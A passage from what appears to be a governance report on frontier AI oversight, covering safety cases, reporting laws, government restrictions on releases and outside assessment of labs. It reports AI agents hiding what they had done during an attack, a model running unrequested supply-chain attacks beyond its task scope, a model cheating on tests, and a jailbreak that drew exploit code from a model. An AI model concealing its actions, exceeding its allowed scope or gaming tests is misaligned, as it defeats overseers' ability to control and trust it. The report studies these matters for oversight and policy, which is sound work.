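Zero successes in 50 attempts supports only the first of these, and only if the testers drew out the model's full ability, the model did not fail on purpose, and the test resembles a real attack. The writer of a safety case has to state these assumptions and give evidence for them, so a reviewer who doubts one can see what depends on it instead of having to guess from a score alone.

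Much of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) follows this pattern. Anthropic divides its argument about misaligned models into eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the seventh is that the company has considered enough of the possible threats. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations, that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

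Claims that each look safe can still add up to a weak argument. If a conclusion needs five independent claims to be true, and each has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is

0.95^5 = 0.77

A second safety argument can reduce risk by backing up the first. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a company is wrong about a model lacking an ability, and a 10 per cent chance that its protections would fail. If harm requires both errors and they are independent, its probability is at most 1 per cent. But the errors may share a cause. A model that can hide its abilities from testers may also be able to hide its actions from a monitor, in which case the risk could be much closer to 10 per cent. A reviewer should therefore check whether the two claims depend on the same evidence.

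Since October 2024, Anthropic has required a case of this kind rather than fixed tests alone. It had concluded that fixed tests could miss emerging risks or be too strict, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. But a company can adjust an argument more easily than a pass mark after seeing the results. Anthropic also concedes that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment.

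The company that wants to go ahead usually both writes the case for doing so and judges it. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is one of Anthropic's own models and hardly an independent critic. Outside reviewers are better placed to challenge the argument.

### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how much can depend on the wording. The company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and the automation of research plausibly accounts for a large part of the speedup. The doubling counts whether Anthropic observes it or expects it.

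Doubling here means making two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. A year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended share prospectus that it had met this threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both judgements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

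The measurements were very close to the threshold. In August Anthropic had reported that progress was speeding up by a factor of less than 2. METR, which read the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures and considered it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that in November METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3. With a range that wide, the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little, and whoever has the burden of proof will probably lose the argument.

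It seems right to let a forecast count toward a decision, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is done. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders cannot easily check a forecast. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind, or disclose how much acceleration it expected from them and when.

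It is also unclear what the determination obliges Anthropic to do. Some of its strictest commitments apply to "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross this threshold. These commitments include outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports and, in certain situations, delaying development. They may not apply yet if the company has met the threshold but none of its current models has. The commitment to delay can also cover a model that Anthropic will develop "imminently", but someone has to decide whether the next model qualifies. In the prospectus, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

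### The change to Anthropic's pause commitment

On 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards in place. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies do not.

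Anthropic still commits to delay in two cases. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one too. That delay lasts only until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second case is when its own protections fall short and it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has a strong case for safety.

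Both commitments depend on evidence about other companies' unreleased models, which is hard to get. If Anthropic does not know how far its competitors have got, it has no obligation to wait. Under the old promise, missing safeguards alone were enough to stop the work. Anthropic has since clarified that it may also pause in other situations, but it does not have to.

Anthropic's reason is that total risk depends on all developers. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. TuttoTech reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has made the same argument. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that the company also blamed a political climate that favours competitiveness and growth over safety.

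The argument against halting is stronger for a long halt than for a short one. Anthropic could well lose its place among the leading developers if it paused for a year, but probably not if it spent a few weeks finishing the safeguards. The argument also depends on competitors carrying on regardless, which is hard to predict. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the promise. But he argues that people had relied on the promise, and that dropping it makes it harder for other laboratories and governments to trust Anthropic in future agreements. In a second post, he calls the new policy a plan rather than a set of commitments, since the company can change it at any time. He still thinks the Risk Reports are worth having, as are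 the chances for executives, the board and the Trust to block a major advance. TuttoTech also mentions the worry that, without fixed thresholds, the risk could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

Since April 2025, OpenAI has similarly allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would still have to remain more protective than the competitor's. Anthropic's procedure requires approval from the board and the Trust, a check that OpenAI does not mention in this summary.

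Anthropic has since postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model without being obliged to. It wants to use the time to improve its protection against theft and its control over the model's behaviour, and it may wait longer if these are not ready. According to The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*, it will also try a rule that bars staff from using a new frontier model to help build more powerful ones for the first 14 days after training, except for safety research. This could give reviewers two weeks to study a new model before staff use it to speed up work on its successor.

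Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he wants to slow it down. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. As chief executive, he would have a large say in that judgement. The company's plan to sell shares to the public could make stopping more expensive. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. But in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test will come when the public benefit conflicts with profit.

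## What policy staff do with a finding: laws, governments and disclosure

While executives decide whether a model goes ahead, policy staff deal with people outside the company who may need to know about the finding. They help find outside experts when the company is defining the threat, and they check whether a test result triggers a legal duty. They also advise on who should get access, notify the authorities and work out what to publish. Leaving these jobs until late can cause serious problems. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model three days after its release, and the argument that followed was mostly about what the threat was.

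### Defining the threat with outsiders

A laboratory can measure what its model does, but other people often know more about what attackers can already do without it. In the United States, some of that knowledge is classified. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

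A company could therefore learn that its model exceeds the government's threshold without learning exactly why. Policy staff can prepare by finding out which agency to ask and which employees have the security clearance to hear the answer.

A simpler question for outside experts is whether existing tools can already do the same thing. OpenAI's "net new" condition for tracking a capability depends on the answer, and testers can find part of that answer in an afternoon by giving older models the same prompts.

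### What the law requires before release

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

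*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but a frightening test result does not by itself start that deadline. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

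Suppose testers discover in March that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks. If the company keeps the model in-house, the state learns of the finding through a summary of the risks from internal use, which the company must send every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. If the company releases the model in June, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment by the day of release. Even giving the model to a few business customers counts as release, but giving it to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not.

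The Hugging Face attack would be harder to classify. It apparently injured nobody, but Manning said the agents had tried to hide what they had done, and the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. Somebody at OpenAI would have had to judge whether this raised catastrophic risk enough to require a report. If it did, and the 15 days began when OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 20 July, the report was due by 4 August.

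Illinois set a tighter deadline in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In the same example, the report would have been due by 23 July. Illinois was also the first state to require independent safety audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes. A pre-enactment version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also calls for summaries of internal-use risk every three months.

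Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes New York's RAISE Act as sharing a template with the other two states' laws, with closely matching definitions, thresholds and structure. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

In Europe, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that, since 2 August 2026, the Office can also demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Most companies' day-to-day duties come from a Code of Practice, which is voluntary, but companies that sign it are presumed to comply with the Act. The Code specifies the stages of development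 at which a company must disclose information, but gives the company considerable freedom to decide what is relevant.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially changed model | By the day of release | The public | Enacted 29 September 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Same |
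| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Same |
| California SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours from discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Same |
| New York RAISE Act | Close to California's | Set by the Act | State authorities and the public | In effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general | In effect 1 January 2027 |
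| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audit | Redacted report within 30 days of receiving it | The public, the agency and the attorney general | From 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Request from the AI Office | When the Office asks | AI Office | Same |

The state laws are better at creating a record than at stopping anything. California's Office of Emergency Services can review an incident report, and it or the attorney general can pass the report to the Governor, the Legislature or the federal government, but the reporting rules do not let the Office halt a model. Lawmakers also softened the bill before passing it, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that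 takes in $500 million. They also replaced public disclosure of internal-use assessments with the confidential summaries.

One defence of SB 53 is that its purpose is to gather evidence, a view Ziosi (2026) takes in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law trusts them to design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. This is a reasonable way to learn about a new technology, but it means the March finding takes three months to reach people who may have no power over the model.

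### The restriction of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic says that in the weeks before launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff together spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards.

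Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government became aware of their report. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own staff, from using either model. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

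According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had described its evidence only verbally. The company replied that the jailbreak was narrow, that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases of frontier models.

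The government explained much less in public. Fortune (2026) reports that officials feared users could get round the safeguards. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

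In the meantime Anthropic had compared Fable 5 with other models more thoroughly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and users had already complained that Fable was too restrictive, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* points out.

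If the comparison is right, the researchers had found a gap in the safeguards rather than an unexpected capability, and the suspension did little for security. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a commercial reason to want this result. Officials who hear of a way past the safeguards on a model this good at hacking can't tell immediately what the method makes possible, so a halt of a few days seems defensible. Eighteen days is harder to justify, because Anthropic had checked at least GPT-5.5 by the evening of the first day. An agreed method for judging such reports might have settled the question within a week.

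Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

1. Capability gain: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker models.

2. Breadth: how many different kinds of attack it works for.

3. Ease of weaponisation: how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack.

4. Discoverability: how easily someone else could get hold of the technique.

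Anthropic has not published a score for the Amazon finding. By Anthropic's account, the technique produced no capability gain and had little breadth. But it was essentially to ask the model to read code and fix its flaws, which is very easy to do and fairly easy to think of. Adding up the four scores could therefore rate a harmless technique as moderately serious. It would make more sense to multiply them, or to ignore the last two when there is no capability gain.

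The case also shows that if a government wants to exclude only some users, a company that cannot tell them apart from the rest has to exclude everybody. Policy staff can ask before launch for controls that distinguish these groups, while engineers still have time to build them.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks later, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. By then, OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month, including in meetings between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI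 releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

The concern behind the request was that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, had become much better at cybersecurity. No single alarming result seems to have prompted the request. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) concludes that the model was below the Critical threshold. It also concedes that benchmarks cannot cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools, and gives this as one reason for a phased release.

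The government's reported reason was instead to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). This is consistent with OpenAI's test results, because a model can be below a company's threshold and still worry an agency that has different secrets to protect.

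The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. OpenAI said the process involved sending names to the government and getting feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The company said it did not want this process to become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from many users, including cyber defenders. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would release the model publicly on 9 July.

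Officials and outsiders still disagree about whether the government gave permission. A source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that no permission "is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. The June order rules out using its framework to create mandatory licensing, but a company that had just watched Anthropic lose two models may not have felt free to refuse a request. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules, according to Roytburg and Nolan.

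OpenAI's public release came 13 days after the preview began, and it never had to withdraw anything. This may be because its discussion with the government took place before launch, when a delay disappoints customers but does not take away something they are already using. Briefing the government early seems to be a less important difference, since Anthropic says it had also worked closely with the government for ten weeks.

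### Thirty days before release

The June order outlines a possible regular version of this process, in which developers could voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order replaced a stronger draft that Trump rejected hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

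Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a broader scheme in July. Laboratories would share models for review up to 30 days before release. This would be voluntary at first, though he suggested it could later become mandatory. Reviewers would test for cyber and biological dangers and for agents that try to get round their safeguards, and would update the tests every quarter. Business Standard reports that the scheme would cover open and closed models from any country, but exempt start-ups and universities whose models are not at the frontier.

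Thirty days is enough for most of the tests that companies run now. A bottleneck assessment usually takes a couple of weeks at most, which leaves time to repeat a surprising result. Thirty days is too short for a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, which lasted eight weeks. Reviewers would also get the model after employees had been using it, so they would still depend on the company to report findings about internal use.

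On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on what they called superintelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump described it as morally binding, but NDTV Profit reported that nobody can enforce it in court. These measures may help a finding reach a company's directors, but none of them requires the company to tell the government about it.

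Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). An intelligence chief could probably act quickly on a warning about cyberattacks, but that doesn't mean a company would have to send him one.

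### When publishing a finding helps attackers

A company that publishes a new way to misuse its model tells readers how to do it. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect public safety, national security, cybersecurity or trade secrets, but they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

Policy staff can often publish a conclusion without the method behind it. OpenAI told the public that Sol could find parts of a browser attack but not assemble a complete one, which helps readers judge the risk while giving criminals very little they can use. The timing of a disclosure can also help limit misuse. Anthropic described the Amazon technique in general terms on the day it switched Fable 5 off, when nobody could try it on that model.

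Secrecy also has a cost, because attackers may find the same thing for themselves. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each week that they discover a software flaw that a model has already found. Over eight weeks of silence the chance that they find it is

1 − 0.95^8 = 0.34

The software's owner should therefore hear about the flaw immediately, even if the public isn't told until it is fixed. The June order directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with industry to check vulnerability reports and coordinate fixes. If it works, American policy staff will have one more place to send such a finding. Anthropic has committed to taking part.

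Companies can use redactions to hide embarrassing information as well as dangerous information, particularly by claiming trade secrets. Illinois's audits partly address this. In the version of the law from before enactment, the auditor gets the unredacted text of whatever the company publishes under the law. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

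Even unredacted documents leave out some important information. Martino Lena points to capability tests of GPT-6 Astra in which OpenAI counted refusals as successes. This is a cautious choice, but another laboratory might count them as failures and publish a much lower score for a similar model. She wants the AI Office to maintain a public list of the points at which developers make such choices, so that companies have to explain each choice in a comparable form. The explanations would take companies a modest amount of work and reveal nothing to attackers.

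### Reporting risks and lobbying

The people who tell a government about a dangerous model may also be trying to influence the rules for it. Anthropic says it worked with five groups of US officials while they developed the approach in the June order. Two of those groups were the White House offices that later asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. OpenAI was helping to develop the order's framework for future releases in the same weeks that it wanted the government to approve, or at least not object to, the release of a model.

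This gives a company reasons to play down a finding to avoid a delay, or to exaggerate a danger to justify rules its smaller competitors cannot afford. Officials may find such distortions hard to notice, since much of what they know comes from the company. Even the public evidence that CAISI approved of Fable's safeguards comes from Anthropic, which reports that the centre's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

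People also move between these jobs. According to the author notes in *Trust but Verify*, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and Ball, the critic of informal licensing, is now at OpenAI. Another contributor, Michael Chen, went to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. These moves don't show that anyone gave bad advice, and a regulator badly needs people who understand the subject.

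A fair reply to the worry about lobbying is that if companies could not discuss policy with the officials they inform, those officials would write rules with less knowledge of how testing works. Companies also do not always argue for less regulation. While complying with a directive it thought mistaken, Anthropic still said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Such a process would restrict Anthropic too, although it would also protect the company from another directive like that one.

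Separating the two jobs seems better than banning either. A company could send the government its test results in writing, have the safety staff who produced them there to answer questions, and discuss legislation at a different meeting with different people. OpenAI did part of this when it kept technical experts in Washington during CAISI's tests. SB 53 gives some legal support to this approach by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so an optimistic reading of an uncertain test would probably be legal.

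## How outsiders check the process

Governments learn much of what they know about a model from the company that built it, so it helps if somebody else can check. Outsiders can test the model, review the company's argument that the risk is acceptable, or find out whether the company followed its own procedure. These checks need different kinds of access, and a company that allows one may still refuse the others.

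| Check | Question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | What can it do, and what does it tend to do? | The model with and without its safeguards, its written reasoning, and time for many attempts |
| Reviewing the risk argument | Does the evidence support the company's conclusion? | The unredacted report, the data behind it, and the people who wrote it |
| Checking the procedure | Did the finding reach the right people in time, and did they do what the policy required? | Dated records of results and decisions, internal messages, and staff who can speak freely |

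In the Medicare breach, for example, an outsider who tested the model might have learned that it could get into a government website, but not why OpenAI took so long to tell anyone in Australia. To find that out, somebody would have to read internal messages and ask staff who decided to wait.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes outsiders who examine how a developer did its own assessment from those who apply independent methods. Someone who rechecks the developer's work can catch a bad calculation or a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. But a reviewer who stays within the company's list of dangers will probably miss the same unexpected abilities the company missed, while independent testers at least bring a different list.

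### Testing a model from outside

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it remote access to the finished model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also let METR read the model's unedited reasoning and updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. The post still reported how often Sol cheated, so OpenAI evidently allowed some embarrassing findings, but readers can't tell whether it asked METR to remove others.

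A company may also change its safeguards after outsiders have tested them. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards on GPT-5.5, an earlier model, and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI could not properly test that final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim. Outsiders need to test again after a late fix, and the launch schedule has to leave time for that.

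Testers also need to keep their questions secret. If a company sees them, it might train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores would mean less. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark whose secure computation took just over a minute. It also quotes three Google DeepMind researchers, who wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The researchers expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments.

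### UK AISI's result for GPT-6 Astra

On 28 September 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out simulated supply-chain attacks that nobody had requested, against targets outside the scope of its task. A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through software or a supplier that the victim trusts. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

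The 29.2 per cent figure is more relevant to OpenAI's own staff than to customers. Staff sometimes run models without the public safeguards, as they did in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. Customers get a version with safeguards, and few of them give it tasks like these, so the figure does not measure how often Astra would attack somebody during their ordinary work.

Testers need enough runs to notice this sort of behaviour. If the runs are independent, a tester who makes ten of them has about a 52 per cent chance of seeing no attacks from Sol (0.937^10) and about a 3 per cent chance of seeing none from Astra (0.708^10). For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one attack, the tester would need 47 runs with Sol and nine with Astra. An outsider with only a day or two of access might reasonably have reported nothing unusual about Sol.

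UK AISI published its result 25 days after OpenAI began rolling out Astra. OpenAI may well have known about it earlier, since the institute had tested a pre-release version. When the company received the result matters more for a release decision than when the public did.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* described third-party assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about capabilities and safeguards. A year later, the company agreed to let some outsiders work on its premises. On 16 November 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which evaluate AI models, and with Goodfire, which studies how models work internally.

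| Assessor | Subject | Length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months | Two public reports, with possible redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Not stated |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | A public report covering released models only |
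| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not stated | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

All four pilots focus mainly on how models behave and whether OpenAI's tests and monitors work, rather than on what the models can do. They could still turn up surprises. ITPro reports that OpenAI wrote that the access would help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".

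Apollo Research has to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the team's size as six. They can consult code, training data and checkpoints, but only for models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it agreed not to do so simply because the information is unfavourable.

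OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion. Under terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. That right is valuable, but readers still won't know what the missing evidence would have shown.

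METR has more freedom within a single training run. It can decide what to look for and which experiments to try, using checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. The two had also provisionally agreed on an assessment of the monitors but had not settled its scope. The passages on METR that thezvi quotes from the announcement give no end date or publication terms.

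Transluce has published its conditions in the most detail. Its staff get six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, many records of earlier runs, and safety case documents. They can also ask for more, and Transluce promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to report which requests OpenAI approved or declined. OpenAI pays for computing power and equipment but not for Transluce's work, and it must approve the staff who take part.

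Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models. The models behind the Medicare breach and most of the Hugging Face attack were never meant for release, so under these terms Transluce could not have published results from testing them. But the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. Directors could therefore learn of a worrying result even if the public never does, and when a decision is urgent, informing them is arguably more useful than informing the public.

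Goodfire's position is different because its findings go mainly to the researchers who will use them to improve the models. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Thezvi thinks its arrangement with OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. The work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that helps fix a model is not well placed to judge it independently.

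None of these pilots covers how OpenAI turns a test result into a decision. OpenAI and Transluce intend to look at that, including how results inform releases, in a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. The details were not final when Transluce announced the pilot.

### Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access

On 12 September, Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", matching a commitment Anthropic had just made. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilots as much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

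OpenAI's explanation is that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations. A spokesperson told NPR that the company expected to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and ask OpenAI to confirm things they have heard informally. In the announcement, OpenAI also described balancing deep access with security and confidentiality. It connected the pilots to its commitments under the White House accord, which calls for independent assessment but not employee-like access.

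Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. This would discourage an employee who had already warned executives about poor monitoring without result.

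Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not leave OpenAI with the final say over so much of what assessors examine. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but OpenAI also granted less access than METR considers ideal. In October, METR had written that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

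Nathan Calvin, another critic, considers METR's assignment extremely narrow but calls the agreements reasonable collaborations if they lead to broader ones. That seems fair. The pilots run for weeks or months, whereas the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR's report had six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that often made mistakes. OpenAI also has good reasons to keep some information secret, such as details that would help someone steal a model, but those reasons don't explain very well why it should choose which employees can speak to the assessors.

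By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had treated the pilot assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale think this could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite answer. If Meinke is right, Apollo could hardly judge one of its four claims, whether models have tried to subvert control during internal use. Apollo can at least report this problem publicly before the pilot ends.

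### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The terms for talking to employees look worse now that OpenAI has dismissed three of its safety researchers. According to thezvi, OpenAI's reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while collaborating with outsiders on safety. All three had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report.

One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in their access. Altman had already promised far more, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He says nobody had a good answer. All three former employees see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise, and say the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

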